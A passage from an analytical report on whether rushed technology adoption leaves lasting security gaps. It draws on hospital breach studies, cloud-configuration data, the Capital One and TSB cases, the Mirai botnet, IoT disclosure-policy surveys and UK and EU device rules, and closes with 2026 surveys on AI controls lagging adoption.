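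Technical debt might make these delays longer, even if messy code contains no more vulnerabilities than tidy code. If a 42% rise in complexity slows a project's output by 22%, as estimated, and repairs slow by the same proportion, each repair would take about 28% longer (1 ÷ 0.78 = 1.28). If the number of flaws also rose by 30%, as warnings did in the Cursor study, the total days that flaws stayed open would rise by about two-thirds (1.30 ÷ 0.78 = 1.67).

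That is probably too pessimistic. Many warnings are harmless, and a programmer can often update a borrowed package without understanding the complicated code around it. A team can also use AI to make repairs. If AI halved the time each repair took, flaws in the team's software would stay open for about 17% fewer days in total than before the team adopted it (1.67 × 0.5 = 0.83). The team would need to spend some of the time it saved on repairs, though, and a manager who has just seen its output jump may already have promised that time to customers.

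## What happened when organisations moved to the cloud and to electronic records?

Hospitals offer some of the best evidence on how long the damage from a new system lasts. US hospitals have to report data breaches, and industry databases record which systems each hospital uses, so researchers can follow the same hospital before and after a change. The reports leave out breaches that hospitals failed to notice. They also don't record whether the hospital rushed the change, so these studies mostly measure the effect of adopting a system rather than of rushing it.

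### Breaches after hospitals changed systems

In the short term, US hospitals that adopted cloud storage had more breaches by outsiders and more accidental breaches by their own staff. The link with outside breaches then weakened until it was no longer statistically significant. Accidental breaches eventually became less common than they would probably have been without cloud storage. Malicious breaches by staff had no clear link with cloud storage.

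This fits the idea that managers are distracted until a new system works. The direct evidence for that idea is anecdotal, from published interviews with technology executives. Staff may also have learned to use the system, or the cloud suppliers may have improved their own security.

A temporary rise in breaches can do permanent harm. Suppose cloud storage causes two extra breaches a year per 100 hospitals for two years, and then prevents one a year. After six years, the total number of breaches is the same as it would have been without cloud storage. But the patients whose records were exposed in the four extra breaches can't get their privacy back, and the patients who benefit later are mostly different people.

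Electronic health records seem to have had a larger effect than cloud storage. Kim and Kwon (2019), in *How Do EHRs and a Meaningful Use Initiative Affect Breaches of Patient Information?*, found that the risk of a breach was 3.081 times higher after a hospital adopted them. Most of the increase came from accidents, and the risk rose more in larger hospitals. Installing more components of a records system didn't necessarily add to the risk, which suggests that the risk comes mainly from storing data digitally and from how staff use it. Better detection could also explain part of the increase, because a computer can record who opened a file, while a missing paper folder may go unnoticed.

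Kim and Kwon also examined "meaningful use", a federal programme that paid hospitals for meeting set standards for using electronic records. The programme is the closest thing to an outside deadline in these studies, because the money gave hospitals a reason to move sooner than they otherwise might have. Hospitals that pursued the programme had 1.771 times the risk of accidental breaches, although the effect on the total number of breaches wasn't significant.

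This result fits the concern about haste, but the programme changed more than the speed of adoption. It encouraged doctors and nurses to use electronic records more, which creates more opportunities for mistakes however quickly hospitals adopt the records. It also required hospitals to set up security procedures, which should have prevented some breaches. Hospitals chose whether to take part, so those that did may have already differed from those that didn't.

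In *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, Kwon and Johnson studied what happened after hospitals formally declared that they had met the programme's first set of standards. They matched these hospitals with similar ones and used difference-in-differences. The table compares their results with those for cloud storage.

| Change | Breaches by outsiders | Accidental breaches by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting cloud storage | More at first, then no clear difference | More at first, then fewer |
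| Meeting the meaningful-use standards | Fewer at first, then no further improvement | More at first, then fewer |

Accidental breaches followed the same course in both cases, which is good evidence that this kind of damage is usually temporary. Breaches by outsiders followed a different course in each case. The security procedures that came with the federal standards may explain why those hospitals avoided the early rise.

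The retailer with the email agent could expect something similar. Its clerks would make mistakes in the first few months, such as forwarding a draft to the wrong customer, then gradually make fewer. But practice wouldn't make the agent's administrator account any safer, because the clerks never see it.

### Mergers and attackers' timing

Mergers also bring sudden change, since staff have to join two computer systems while patients still depend on both. In *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals*, Clement (2023) studied US hospital mergers and breaches from 2010 to 2022. Hospitals that merge may differ from those that never do, so Clement compared merging hospitals with others whose mergers were at least two years away. In the two years around a deal's closing, the chance of a breach was about 6% at merging hospitals, compared with 3% in the comparison group.

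Most of the increase came from hacking. Mistakes and misconduct by staff also rose, by around 30%, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The timing of the hacking is more surprising:

| Chance of a hacking breach | Comparison hospitals | Merging hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Year before the deal closed | 0.14% | 1.41% |
| Year after the deal closed | 0.38% | 1.19% |

About 60% of the extra hacking happened before the deal closed (1.27 of 2.08 percentage points), when nobody had started to join the systems. Clement argues that news of a merger attracts attackers, who may reason that a hospital with the money to buy another can also pay a ransom. Ransomware attacks, which lock a victim's data until the victim pays, rose especially strongly in this period.

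The early rise may have other causes. Clement notes that a hospital's technology staff are already busy with the merger before it closes, so they may be neglecting their usual work. The buyer also inspects the other hospital's systems at this stage and might find breaches that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Neglected work would be a harm caused by taking on too much at once, but better detection would raise the number of recorded breaches without making the hospitals less secure.

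The extra hacking after closing is easier to blame on the change of systems. Clement attributes it to new weaknesses created when staff combine incompatible systems. But breach rates rose less in deals that involved publicly traded hospitals, which Clement credits to better internal risk control. If Clement is right, careful management can prevent some breaches even during a disruptive change.

### Hospitals that became safer

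Two other studies found that hospitals became safer after they adopted new technology. *Unraveling the Impact of Cloud Adoption on Cybersecurity Risks in Healthcare* (Menon, Jung and Ngac, 2024), a short conference paper, found, in data from 2011 to 2017, that hospitals with cloud applications were less likely to have a breach. The authors describe the result as preliminary.

This may not contradict the findings on cloud storage. A supplier that runs an application, rather than just storing files, also takes over much of the work of securing it. A study that reports one average for the whole period could also show no effect, or a net benefit, because the later benefit offsets the early damage. A company that looked only at the average could easily miss a dangerous first year.

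The other study, *Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure?* (Zhang, Pang and Wattal, 2019), concerns health information exchanges, networks through which separate hospitals share patients' records. Sharing gives attackers more ways in, which could lead to more breaches, but according to the study, hospitals that join an exchange also sign agreements that require security measures and make them accountable for incidents. One exchange can expel a member that doesn't promptly deal with a breach. Exchanges also offer members training.

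An early draft by Zhang and colleagues covered 2010 to 2014, when about 4% of hospitals had a breach in an average year. Their estimates of the benefit depended heavily on the method:

| Method | Change in the yearly chance of a breach |
|---|---|
| Compare hospitals, adjusting for size and other traits | −0.7 percentage points |
| Follow each hospital before and after it joins | −2.7 points |
| Use regional conditions to predict which hospitals join | −7.0 points |

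The last figure can't be right for a typical hospital, because a 4% chance can't fall by seven percentage points. It is also very imprecise. A later version of the research, which the Fox School of Business summarises, covers more than 3,000 hospitals from 2010 to 2015. It reports that joining an exchange cut the likelihood of a breach by 35%. From a base of 4%, that would be a fall of about 1.4 points, which is much more believable.

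In the draft, hospitals that already had at least five of ten common security tools saw their yearly chance of a breach fall by 3.6 percentage points after they joined. Hospitals with fewer tools saw no significant improvement, so the rules may help only organisations with the staff and equipment to follow them. The study still supports the case for stressing liability and defaults, because connecting more systems did not have to lead to more breaches when the connection came with enforceable security requirements.

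### Old servers keep their old settings

Breach counts can fall because attackers lose interest or staff become more careful, even if nobody fixes the original security gaps. Data on cloud settings show more directly whether organisations fixed those gaps.

A server that a company rents from Amazon can ask an internal service for temporary credentials, which let it use the company's other data and systems. An attacker who tricks a web application on the server into making this request and passing on the answer gets the credentials too. In 2019 Amazon released a safer version of the service, IMDSv2, which helps prevent this. For full protection, a company has to enforce the new version so that the old one stops working.

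Few companies enforced the safer version at first. An early Datadog study, *State of AWS Security*, found that only 7% of servers enforced it. By 2024, Datadog found that the share had risen to 32%. It was 42% for servers launched in the previous two weeks, but only 10% for those more than a year old.

Companies fixed their older servers very slowly. Even if none of those servers had the protection at first, companies had added it to only a tenth of them after a year or more, which is at most about 2.6% a quarter. The slower rate in the earlier example of a company with 100 agents that lacked logs was 5% a quarter. Protection probably spread somewhat faster than 2.6% a quarter, because companies often replace an old server instead of changing its settings, and the replacement counts as new.

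Technical difficulty doesn't explain much of the delay. About 70% of servers had used only the safer version in the previous two weeks, but 32% enforced it. The difference, roughly 38% of servers, could have enforced it without losing anything. Two weeks of records might miss a monthly task that still needs the old version, but a company could check for that. Many of these gaps probably remained because nobody had a reason to look.

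In 2024, 22% of organisations enforced the safer version on none of their servers, and 23% enforced it on all of them. By 2025 about half of all servers had the protection, although Tafani-Dereeper reports in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* that older servers were still less likely to have it. Most of the progress may therefore come from new servers gradually outnumbering old ones.

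### Keys that nobody removes

Long-lived credentials last even longer than old servers. Datadog measured how many of the accounts that have access keys hold one more than three years old:

| Cloud provider | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 20% | 30% |
| Google | about 17% | about 29% |

At Microsoft, the share peaked at about 17% in 2024 and fell to about 13% in 2026, so the trend isn't inevitable.

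Part of the rise at Amazon and Google could come from companies replacing newer keys with safer ways of logging in, rather than from getting worse at removing old ones. Suppose a company has 100 accounts with keys, and 20 of the keys are more than three years old. If it moves 33 of the newer accounts to a safer way of logging in and deletes their keys, the same 20 old keys make up 30% of the remaining 67. Many companies have made this sort of change. The share of organisations whose staff log in to Amazon's management console only through a central company account rose from 55% in 2024 to 63% in 2026.

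Companies leave their oldest access keys alone, and many of these keys seem to serve no purpose. Datadog found that 60% of Amazon accounts with keys had one more than a year old in 2024, and that over half of those accounts had credentials unused for at least 90 days. In 2025 the share with a year-old key was 59%, so a year of warnings had made almost no difference. Companies that use AI services in the cloud are now adding more long-lived keys.

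All these figures come from Datadog's customers, who pay for monitoring and may be more careful than other companies. The mix of customers also varies from year to year, which could explain some of the smaller changes.

None of this is evidence that haste created the gaps, since a patient engineer who launched a server in 2021 and accepted Amazon's default settings would have left the same gap as a hurried one. But the figures do suggest that if a rushed team leaves out a control that nobody will miss, the gap is likely to stay open for years unless somebody replaces the whole system.

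### Public storage before and after a change of default

Cloud providers can also change the default settings for new systems. Companies keep files in online storage folders, which Amazon calls buckets and Microsoft calls containers. An owner who picks the wrong setting can let anyone on the internet read the files, and this mistake has caused many large data breaches. Amazon began blocking public access to new buckets by default in April 2023, and Microsoft did the same for new storage accounts after November 2023.

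| Share of folders open to the public | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1.5% | 1.48% |
| Microsoft | 5% | 2.6% |

Datadog considers these results evidence that secure defaults are extremely powerful. Microsoft's figures support that, since its share of public containers almost halved in the year after the change. But some owners probably also closed or deleted old public containers. If all the old containers had stayed as they were and every new one had been private, the total number of containers would have had to grow by 92% in a year to produce that fall (5 ÷ 2.6 = 1.92), which is possible.

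Amazon's figures are harder to interpret. Datadog published its 2023 edition about seven months after Amazon changed the default, so the table has no figure from before the change. Some buckets are also public on purpose, for example to host a website's images. If most of the remaining 1.5% are deliberate, a default has little left to fix. The share of buckets with a block on public access rose from 73% to 79% in the same year, but Tafani-Dereeper reports that adoption had levelled off by 2025. Amazon's default doesn't cover buckets created before April 2023, so their owners still have to block public access themselves.

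When a protective setting is off by default, some customers don't turn it on. Many companies use Kubernetes, a program that manages applications across a group of servers. In 2024, more than a quarter of the groups running Amazon's version had no audit log, and Datadog attributes this to customers having to turn the log on themselves. A company without this log loses oversight as well as a security control. Still, most groups did have the log, which means that most teams will do some extra work to get it.

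Access limits have improved slowly where the default settings are too permissive. On Google Cloud, 33% of virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) had sensitive permissions in 2024 because they used Google's default account, down from 37% a year earlier. Companies also gave outsiders too much access. About 10% of the connections they set up for other suppliers let the supplier read all the account's data or take over the account.

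### What Capital One's auditors and board missed

The breach at Capital One shows how gaps like these can persist in a large, closely supervised company. The bank began moving its systems to Amazon's cloud in 2015, and in 2019 it disclosed that a former Amazon employee had obtained customers' data. The breach affected 106 million people, according to the Associated Press report *Capital One is fined $80 million for huge data breach* (2020). Banking Dive traces it to a misconfigured firewall, a filter meant to block harmful traffic. Datadog lists it among breaches in which attackers used the credential trick that IMDSv2 helps to prevent.

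The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, set out its findings in the OCC's *Consent Order* (2020). Capital One neither admitted nor denied them. The OCC found failures at several levels:

- Managers didn't establish an effective way to assess the risks before they moved systems to the cloud. They also lacked adequate network controls, protection against data loss and procedures for handling alerts.
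- Internal auditors missed numerous weaknesses in the cloud systems, and didn't effectively report the ones they found to the board's audit committee.
- The board didn't take effective action to hold managers accountable for certain concerns that the auditors did raise.

The first finding describes a check that should have come before the launch. But the order doesn't mention a deadline, so it doesn't show that anyone skipped the check to save time. Capital One's managers may have been in a hurry, or may have thought their existing procedures were good enough for the cloud.

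The case is better evidence about how quickly organisations fix weaknesses. When it announced the penalty, the OCC (2020) also faulted the bank for not correcting the deficiencies promptly. Some of them may have lasted about four years, from the start of the move to the cloud until the breach. The bank had auditors during that time whose job was to look for such problems, but it still didn't fix enough of them.

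Capital One's penalty for its 2019 data breach was $80 million, or about 75 cents for each person affected, though the bank had other costs as well. American Banker reports in *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach* that the bank continued its move to the cloud and that the regulator later lifted its order. The bank evidently could improve its controls while it kept using the cloud, which suggests that the cloud itself wasn't the problem.

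### TSB's fixed date

TSB's failed computer migration in 2018 is a much clearer case of pressure to move quickly. TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, ran on systems that belonged to its former owner, Lloyds. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and wanted to move it onto a new version of Sabadell's own system by the end of 2017.

The *Final Notice* (2022) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of British banks, describes how TSB planned from "right to left", with managers choosing the end date first and then fitting the work in before it. They later told the board that the date had been "deliberately very ambitious" and "based on very little information", and had served as a "forcing mechanism" to make staff and suppliers work quickly.

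This resembles the aggressive deadlines that Austin recommended, but his remedy works only if nobody suffers for being late. TSB's original date and the ones that replaced it were all public, so missing any of them would be embarrassing.

In July 2017 the regulator warned TSB that work was piling up in the final months and could put it under pressure to "cut corners". In September TSB gave up on its November date. Nine days later, before it had finished a new plan, it announced that it would move in the first quarter of 2018. A consultancy had just estimated that at the current pace a reduced set of 38,848 user tests would take until the end of February. TSB's new plan included slightly more tests, and TSB expected to finish nearly all of them by the end of December, but testing continued into April.

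The new plan also contained several principles to reduce risk, and TSB departed from three of them:

- It was supposed to do fewer things at once, but different types of testing still overlapped.
- It was supposed to complete a clean trial transfer of customers' data before it began full rehearsals, but it didn't.
- It was supposed to set aside a separate period to repeat earlier tests, in case later changes to the code had broken something. It ran out of time, although staff repeated some tests as part of other work.

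Unlike the hospital and cloud data, this case includes documentary evidence that a company dropped or weakened planned checks to meet a deadline.

TSB's most obviously damaging omission was its failure to test its new system's two data centres together. They were meant to share the work, and the bank had planned a joint test, but it tested only one. According to the *Final Notice* (2022) from the Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees how firms treat customers, the full test would probably have revealed the fault that later cut people off from internet and mobile banking. Staff were worried that the test would disrupt services already running on the new system. They treated the choice as purely technical, made it outside the proper committee and didn't consider the risk of skipping the test. A later date might have made it easier to find a safe way to run the test, but it wouldn't necessarily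 have made anyone see why it mattered.

### How TSB's board approved the move

TSB had plenty of formal oversight. Its board had independent advisers, a risk department and internal auditors, and outside consultants wrote more than 40 reports. For the final decision on 18 April 2018, the board had a 972-page memo. But much of the crucial information arrived too late or had limits that nobody pointed out.

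Eight days before the decision, the directors learned that there had been no separate period for repeating tests. They said it was important for executives to confirm that the amount of testing was appropriate. The executives replied that they would do so on 18 April, the day of the decision. The last test report arrived on the afternoon of 17 April. A director who was unhappy with it would have had less than a day to argue for a delay, with the date already public and the notice to leave Lloyds's system already served.

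TSB's risk department and internal auditors both supported the move. Some of their reviews covered only part of the subject or described the position on a single date, and the Prudential Regulation Authority found no sign that anyone had specifically discussed these limits with the board at certain crucial points. When TSB drew up its new plan, for example, the auditors found its assumptions satisfactory overall, but they hadn't tested whether the main supplier could fix faults as quickly as the plan required. They identified the speed of these fixes as a risk, and the risk proved real.

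That supplier was a Sabadell subsidiary, which in turn relied on 85 other companies. TSB kept a list of 22 risks to the project but never explicitly assessed the risk that the subsidiary might fail to deliver. TSB did not change the list after the end of 2016. Before the move, the subsidiary sent a letter expressing confidence that the system was ready. The letter was partly a forecast, and some tests were unfinished when the subsidiary wrote it. TSB didn't ask for an updated one.

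TSB also couldn't realistically go back to Lloyds's system once it had moved its customers' data. The board's only real chance to stop the project was therefore before the launch, when it knew least about how the new system would behave.

### The price of waiting

The new system went live on 22 April. The next day, only about 10% of attempts to log in to internet banking succeeded. Most of the harm came from the loss of service, but about 600 customers also had problems with their data, and a few could see other people's statements. TSB received 225,492 complaints, paid £32.7 million in compensation and didn't return to normal until 10 December. The regulators fined it a total of £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England. The Bank reported separately that TSB's former chief information officer had to pay £81,620 because he hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised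 its supplier properly.

Delay would also have been expensive. When Sabadell made its offer for TSB, it estimated that the move would eventually save about £160 million a year. At that rate, a six-month delay would have cost £80 million, almost as much as the fines and compensation combined (£81 million). The comparison is rough, because the full savings were due only in the third year after the takeover, and TSB also had to pay for repairs. But it helps explain why a board might approve a risky launch, since the savings were large and fairly predictable, while the fines were uncertain and came more than four years later.

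TSB's experience also shows that delay alone isn't enough. The bank had already postponed the move by more than five months and still wasn't ready, partly because it hadn't properly investigated why the work was late. Another few months might have prevented the failure if TSB had used them to test both data centres and repeat the earlier tests, but might have changed very little if it had only tried to finish more features.

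TSB repaired most of the damage in under eight months, far faster than most companies remove an old key or change the settings on an old server. It had little choice but to act quickly, because customers complain immediately when they can't reach their money, whereas Capital One's customers had no way to notice a badly configured firewall.

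## Did connected devices become safer without regulation?

A hijacked security camera can attack a distant website while still filming the front door, so its owner, unlike TSB's customers, may have no reason to complain. This makes household devices a hard test of whether markets fix weak security without regulation. Britain's security rules for these devices took effect only in April 2024, so there are several years of evidence on what manufacturers did voluntarily.

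### How factory passwords built a botnet

In 2016 a malicious program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and home routers. Its operators used this botnet, or network of hijacked devices, to flood websites with traffic. In September they hit the news site Krebs on Security with an attack 35 times as large as the average attack on the site. In October an attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix and Twitter.

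The defect was simple. Manufacturers had shipped many devices with the same factory password and let anyone on the internet try to log in. The original version of Mirai needed only a list of 62 usernames and passwords. Antonakakis, April and colleagues, in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, estimated its size from the traffic that infected devices sent out as they searched for others:

| Date | Infected devices |
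|---|---|
| First 20 hours, August 2016 | 64,500 |
| September 2016 | 200,000–300,000 |
| Late November 2016 | about 600,000 |
| Late February 2017 | about 100,000 |

The November peak came after a new version exploited a software flaw in home routers.

The mix of infected devices depended heavily on the market shares and design decisions of a few electronics companies. The researchers could identify the type or maker in only about a third of the responses they collected, so the exact ranking of companies is not very reliable. But if a few companies made most of the vulnerable devices, they could have protected most of the later ones by making a few different decisions.

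The devices' owners had little reason to change the passwords, because the victims were usually strangers in other countries. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had 41.5% of the infected devices, while half of the targets were in the United States. This is an extreme case of the misplaced incentives that Anderson described.

The botnet shrank mainly because telecommunications companies intervened. The number of infected devices on Telefónica's network in Colombia fell by 98.5% in five months, which Antonakakis and colleagues take as a sign that some operators acted against Mirai. Deutsche Telekom sent its customers' routers an automatic update soon after the November attack. Both companies could act on a whole network at once, without waiting for each customer to do something.

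A botnet can shrink even if nobody fixes the passwords on the devices. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the device could be infected again if its password stayed the same. An operator could also block the attackers' traffic without changing anything on the cameras.

### One basic control, year by year

A vulnerability disclosure policy is a public statement of how to report a security flaw. Anyone can check whether a camera's maker has one, which is easier for shoppers than checking how the camera handles passwords. Without a policy, a researcher who finds a flaw may have nobody to tell, and the flaw may remain unfixed until an attacker finds it. A policy is easy to publish, but the company then needs someone to answer the reports.

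The security company Copper Horse has looked for these policies since 2018, working with the IoT Security Foundation. ("IoT" stands for the Internet of Things, a common name for connected devices.) Its researchers list the makers of popular devices at retailers around the world, then search the makers' websites. The 2019 figure in the table comes from a survey of 330 companies, covered in IoT Australia's *IoTSF makes a case for mandatory consumer IoT security* (2020). *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Neve and Rogers, 2024) and *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) provide the latest figures.

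| Year | Manufacturers with a policy |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% |
| 2019 | 13.3% |
| 2020 | 18.9% |
| 2021 | 21.6% |
| 2022 | 27.1% |
| 2023 | 24.0% |
| 2024 | 35.6% |
| 2025 | 40.5% |

The share rose by an average of 4.4 percentage points a year, so manufacturers improved before the law required it. But they knew for much of this time that governments were planning rules, which makes even the early figures an imperfect measure of what manufacturers would do without regulation.

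The list of manufacturers changes every year, which can affect the result as much as the manufacturers' behaviour does. In 2023 Copper Horse expanded its list from 332 companies to 446. The number with a policy rose from 90 to 107, but the share fell from 27% to 24%. Neve and Rogers suggest that the expansion added more small brands with lower-quality products.

The rise in 2025 also needs some unpicking. Copper Horse removed 35 companies that had closed or stopped selling connected devices, and added 68. The published counts imply that almost none of the 35 had a policy. If none did, the steps were:

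| | With a policy | All manufacturers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 list | 163 | 458 | 35.6% |
| After 35 companies left | 163 | 423 | 38.5% |
| After changes at the remaining companies | 183 | 423 | 43.3% |
| After 68 companies joined | 199 | 491 | 40.5% |

The departures alone raised the share by nearly three points, without any company improving. The newcomers lowered it by about the same amount, since only 16 of them had a policy. In a market with many new entrants, the share can therefore stay flat even while established companies improve.

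Panesar and colleagues found that 24 manufacturers without a policy in 2024 had one by 2025. That is about 9% of the roughly 260 that still needed one, or a little over 2% a quarter, about as slow as the repair of old Amazon servers. Five other companies lost theirs, including Tefal, whose product manuals pointed to a policy page that no longer loaded.

Publishing a policy for reporting flaws doesn't guarantee that anyone deals with the reports. In 2024 Casio had a reporting page, but outsiders couldn't open the form because of its permission settings. Peloton, which makes exercise equipment, met the recommended response times for only 11% of reports in 2025. The table therefore probably overstates how many manufacturers have a reporting process that works.

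Bigger brands may do better than the overall figures suggest. Consumer Reports' *Who Ya' Gonna Call?* found that only 28% of 75 makers of popular devices lacked an easily found security contact. Copper Horse also tracks 48 manufacturers that sell to businesses, and 44 had a vulnerability disclosure policy in 2025. Business customers may ask more questions about security before they buy, but these 48 manufacturers are a small, selected group.

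### What the 2040 projection assumes

Panesar and colleagues estimate that every manufacturer will have a policy by about 2040 if adoption continues at the pace in the 2025 survey. The previous edition put the date at 2045. One more year of data moved the estimate by five years, so the date is a rough guide at best.

The projection extends the trend of about four points a year until it reaches 100%. Progress may slow, because the last companies to act are likely to be the least interested. If 9% of the companies without a policy adopted one each year, about 14% of all companies would still lack one in 2040 (59.5% × 0.91¹⁵), even if no new companies joined and no existing ones dropped their policies.

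New laws could bring the date forward. Panesar and colleagues expect European rules to cause a significant increase, so they consider the steady path unlikely. The 2040 date is closer to an estimate of what would happen if governments added no new rules. It isn't a forecast for an unregulated market, because the last two surveys took place after the UK rules began.

### What the law now requires

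The UK rules took effect on 29 April 2024. According to the government's guidance, *Regulations*, they cover three things:

- Manufacturers can't use universal default passwords or ones that are easy to guess.
- They must publish information on how to report security problems.
- They must publish the minimum period for which a product will get security updates.

The ban on shared passwords addresses the defect that Mirai first exploited. The duty on updates is weaker, since a manufacturer must publish how long it will provide them but can choose a short period. Importers and retailers also have duties. The rules exclude medical devices, smart meters, electric-vehicle chargers and most laptops, and since February 2025 they have also excluded vehicles covered by certain other regulations.

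Cooley's *European Tech Regulation* puts the maximum fine at £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, plus up to £20,000 a day if a breach continues. These fines don't make a manufacturer compensate a website attacked through its cameras, so they only partly address the problem of who bears the cost.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further and covers most software as well as devices. Its first duties began on 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due within a month.

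The main requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act start on 11 December 2027. New products must then have secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws when they go on sale (Stanislavova, 2026, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*). Manufacturers will have to fix flaws without delay and provide free security updates, in most cases for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

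Unlike with TSB's deadline, a manufacturer that misses this one can't legally sell a new product in the EU until it has done the security work. Manufacturers could still rush that work and do it poorly. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announced a general standard in November 2026, with more than 30 others still in preparation. Companies that wait for the standard for their type of product may have only a few months to meet it.

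Manufacturers may also do only the minimum. Panesar and colleagues noticed that a draft standard on handling flaws would let a company use its ordinary customer-service address to receive reports from security researchers. They say this has had disastrous results in the past.

### Did the UK rules speed up adoption?

The share of manufacturers with a policy rose by 11.6 percentage points between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, the largest yearly increase so far, and then by only 4.9 points. Panesar and colleagues conclude that the trend has continued but not accelerated, which they find concerning given how many laws are coming.

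Their conclusion may be too pessimistic. The share rose by about 4.4 points a year on the original list from 2018 to 2022, and by 8.3 points a year from 2023 to 2025 on a longer list that included more weak companies. Expanding the list in 2023 lowered the share just before adoption rose quickly, which is partly why the long-run trend looks steady. But nobody surveyed the longer list before 2023, so the companies on it may already have been improving quickly.

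The content of the new policies is better evidence of the law's effect. Copper Horse uses a test based on the UK rules, which a company passes if its policy indicates roughly how soon it will respond to reports. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of companies with any policy rose by 56 and the number that passed the test rose by 55, from 42 to 97, so policies without a timetable hardly increased. The law probably caused this, because companies adopted the kind of policy it asks for in the year it took effect. Several also mentioned the law on their websites.

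Copper Horse also checks the makers of popular devices at particular shops. The table covers the same 11 retailers each year:

| Makers with a policy | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three UK retailers | 56% | 69% | 87% |
| Five EU retailers | 57% | 61% | 77% |
| Three US retailers | 38% | 45% | 78% |

In a simple difference-in-differences comparison, the UK gained 8.1 points more than the EU and 5.4 points more than the US from 2023 to 2024. This is consistent with an effect from the UK rules, but the UK sample had only 45 entries in 2024, so the extra gain amounts to between two and four entries.

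By 2025 the American retailers had improved even more than the British ones. This is partly because the researchers looked at 29 manufacturers at Walmart in 2024 but only the top 15 in 2025, which left out less popular brands. The UK rules may also have helped American shoppers. A company that sells the same doorbell in both countries needs only one website to publish its policy, so the US doesn't reliably show what happens without regulation.

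Even in Britain, not every manufacturer has complied with the law. Of the 15 manufacturers the researchers checked on Amazon's UK site in 2025, six had no policy. At Currys, John Lewis and Argos, all 15 had one. Across the worldwide list, 72% of companies failed the full test, but some may not sell in Britain and so may have no duty to pass it.

Weak enforcement could explain some of the gap. The Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the UK rules, but none of its published enforcement actions from October 2025 to March 2026 cites the device-security law. They concern cables, doors, toys and foaming soap. The regulator may have privately persuaded companies to comply, but a manufacturer that looked at the list would see little reason to worry about a fine.

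### Old devices and sellers nobody can find

The botnets of 2025 and 2026 show that many connected devices are still insecure. In June 2025 the FBI warned about BadBox 2.0, a botnet of television boxes, projectors and other household devices. Some were infected before they were sold, and others by apps that owners had to install during set-up. The next month Google sued the alleged operators and said the botnet had infected more than 10 million devices.

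In January 2026 the journalist Brian Krebs, whose site Mirai had attacked, reported that a botnet called Kimwolf had infected more than two million devices. Many were cheap television boxes that came with a maintenance feature switched on and no password protecting it. Mirai had exploited much the same defect almost ten years earlier.

The new botnets show that even when well-known brands improve, millions of other devices can still have basic faults. The botnets' larger size doesn't prove that the average device has become less safe, because households own many more devices than they did in 2016 and researchers count infections in different ways.

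Disclosure policies can't do much about this problem. A researcher gains nothing by reporting malicious software to the company that put it there, and some sellers can't be contacted. At Walmart, Panesar and colleagues found a vehicle tracker with no brand name and a connected device from a brand whose website sold trousers. That website and the device's listing later disappeared. Liability also works poorly against companies like these, because fines and damages are hard to collect from a seller no one can find.

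Retailers are easier to find. In November 2025 OPSS ordered a seller in China to withdraw a toy that could choke a child, and the online marketplace AliExpress removed the listing. OPSS could presumably try the same with an insecure camera.

Security rules are harder to apply to devices already in people's homes. The UK ban on shared passwords applies to products that companies sell now, so it doesn't change the password on a camera from 2019. If households replace a tenth of their old devices each year, about three-quarters of those in use when the ban began are still in use in December 2026. Antonakakis and colleagues warned in their study of Mirai that devices whose makers no longer support them would become a growing risk unless someone took them offline.

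### Cheap cameras and company agents

A manufacturer might ship a camera with a shared password because it is rushing to beat a competitor, has a thin profit margin, expects never to pay for the damage from an attack, or employs nobody who knows better. The camera would be the same in each case, and none of these studies recorded which reason applied.

Haste is a poor explanation for the missing policies, at least at companies that have been in business for years. A launch deadline might keep a company from publishing a policy page this month, but not for five years. In November 2023, less than six months before the UK rules began, the IoT Security Foundation (2023) reported that 76% of companies in its survey did not comply. Lack of skill doesn't explain much either, because free guides and templates were available. Most of these companies probably had little to gain from a policy, which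 fits the view that liability matters more than speed.

The retailer with the email agent is better placed than a household to deal with security problems. It employs people who can restrict the agent's account, and it would bear some of the cost of a breach itself. It can also ask its supplier for logs before signing a contract, whereas someone buying a £30 camera can't negotiate what comes with it. Evidence from household devices is therefore likely to be too pessimistic about how well companies will repair their agents.

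The retailer does have one disadvantage, because a hurried engineer may still give a safely configured agent too much access. A camera's owner has no particular reason to weaken the password once the manufacturer gives each camera its own.

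## How wide is the gap between AI adoption and control today?

In surveys from 2026, most large companies admitted that their controls had not kept up with their AI systems, even though a company that buys an AI agent can insist on logs and access limits before anyone uses it. Estimates of the gap vary, largely because the questions and respondents differed, and companies that sell security or monitoring products paid for many of the surveys. Breach investigations and records from cloud systems are more reliable, but they cover only part of the problem.

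### Pressure to approve AI

TrendAI, the part of the security company Trend Micro that sells to businesses, commissioned a survey of 3,700 business and IT decision-makers in early 2026. Trend Micro's *Securing the AI-Powered Enterprise* (2026) reports that 67% felt pressure to approve AI despite security concerns, though some of them may have resisted and some of the concerns may have been minor. The company's announcement, *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026), adds that one in seven described their concerns as "extreme" but overridden to keep pace with competitors and internal demand. That figure doesn't show whether their companies dropped any planned checks.

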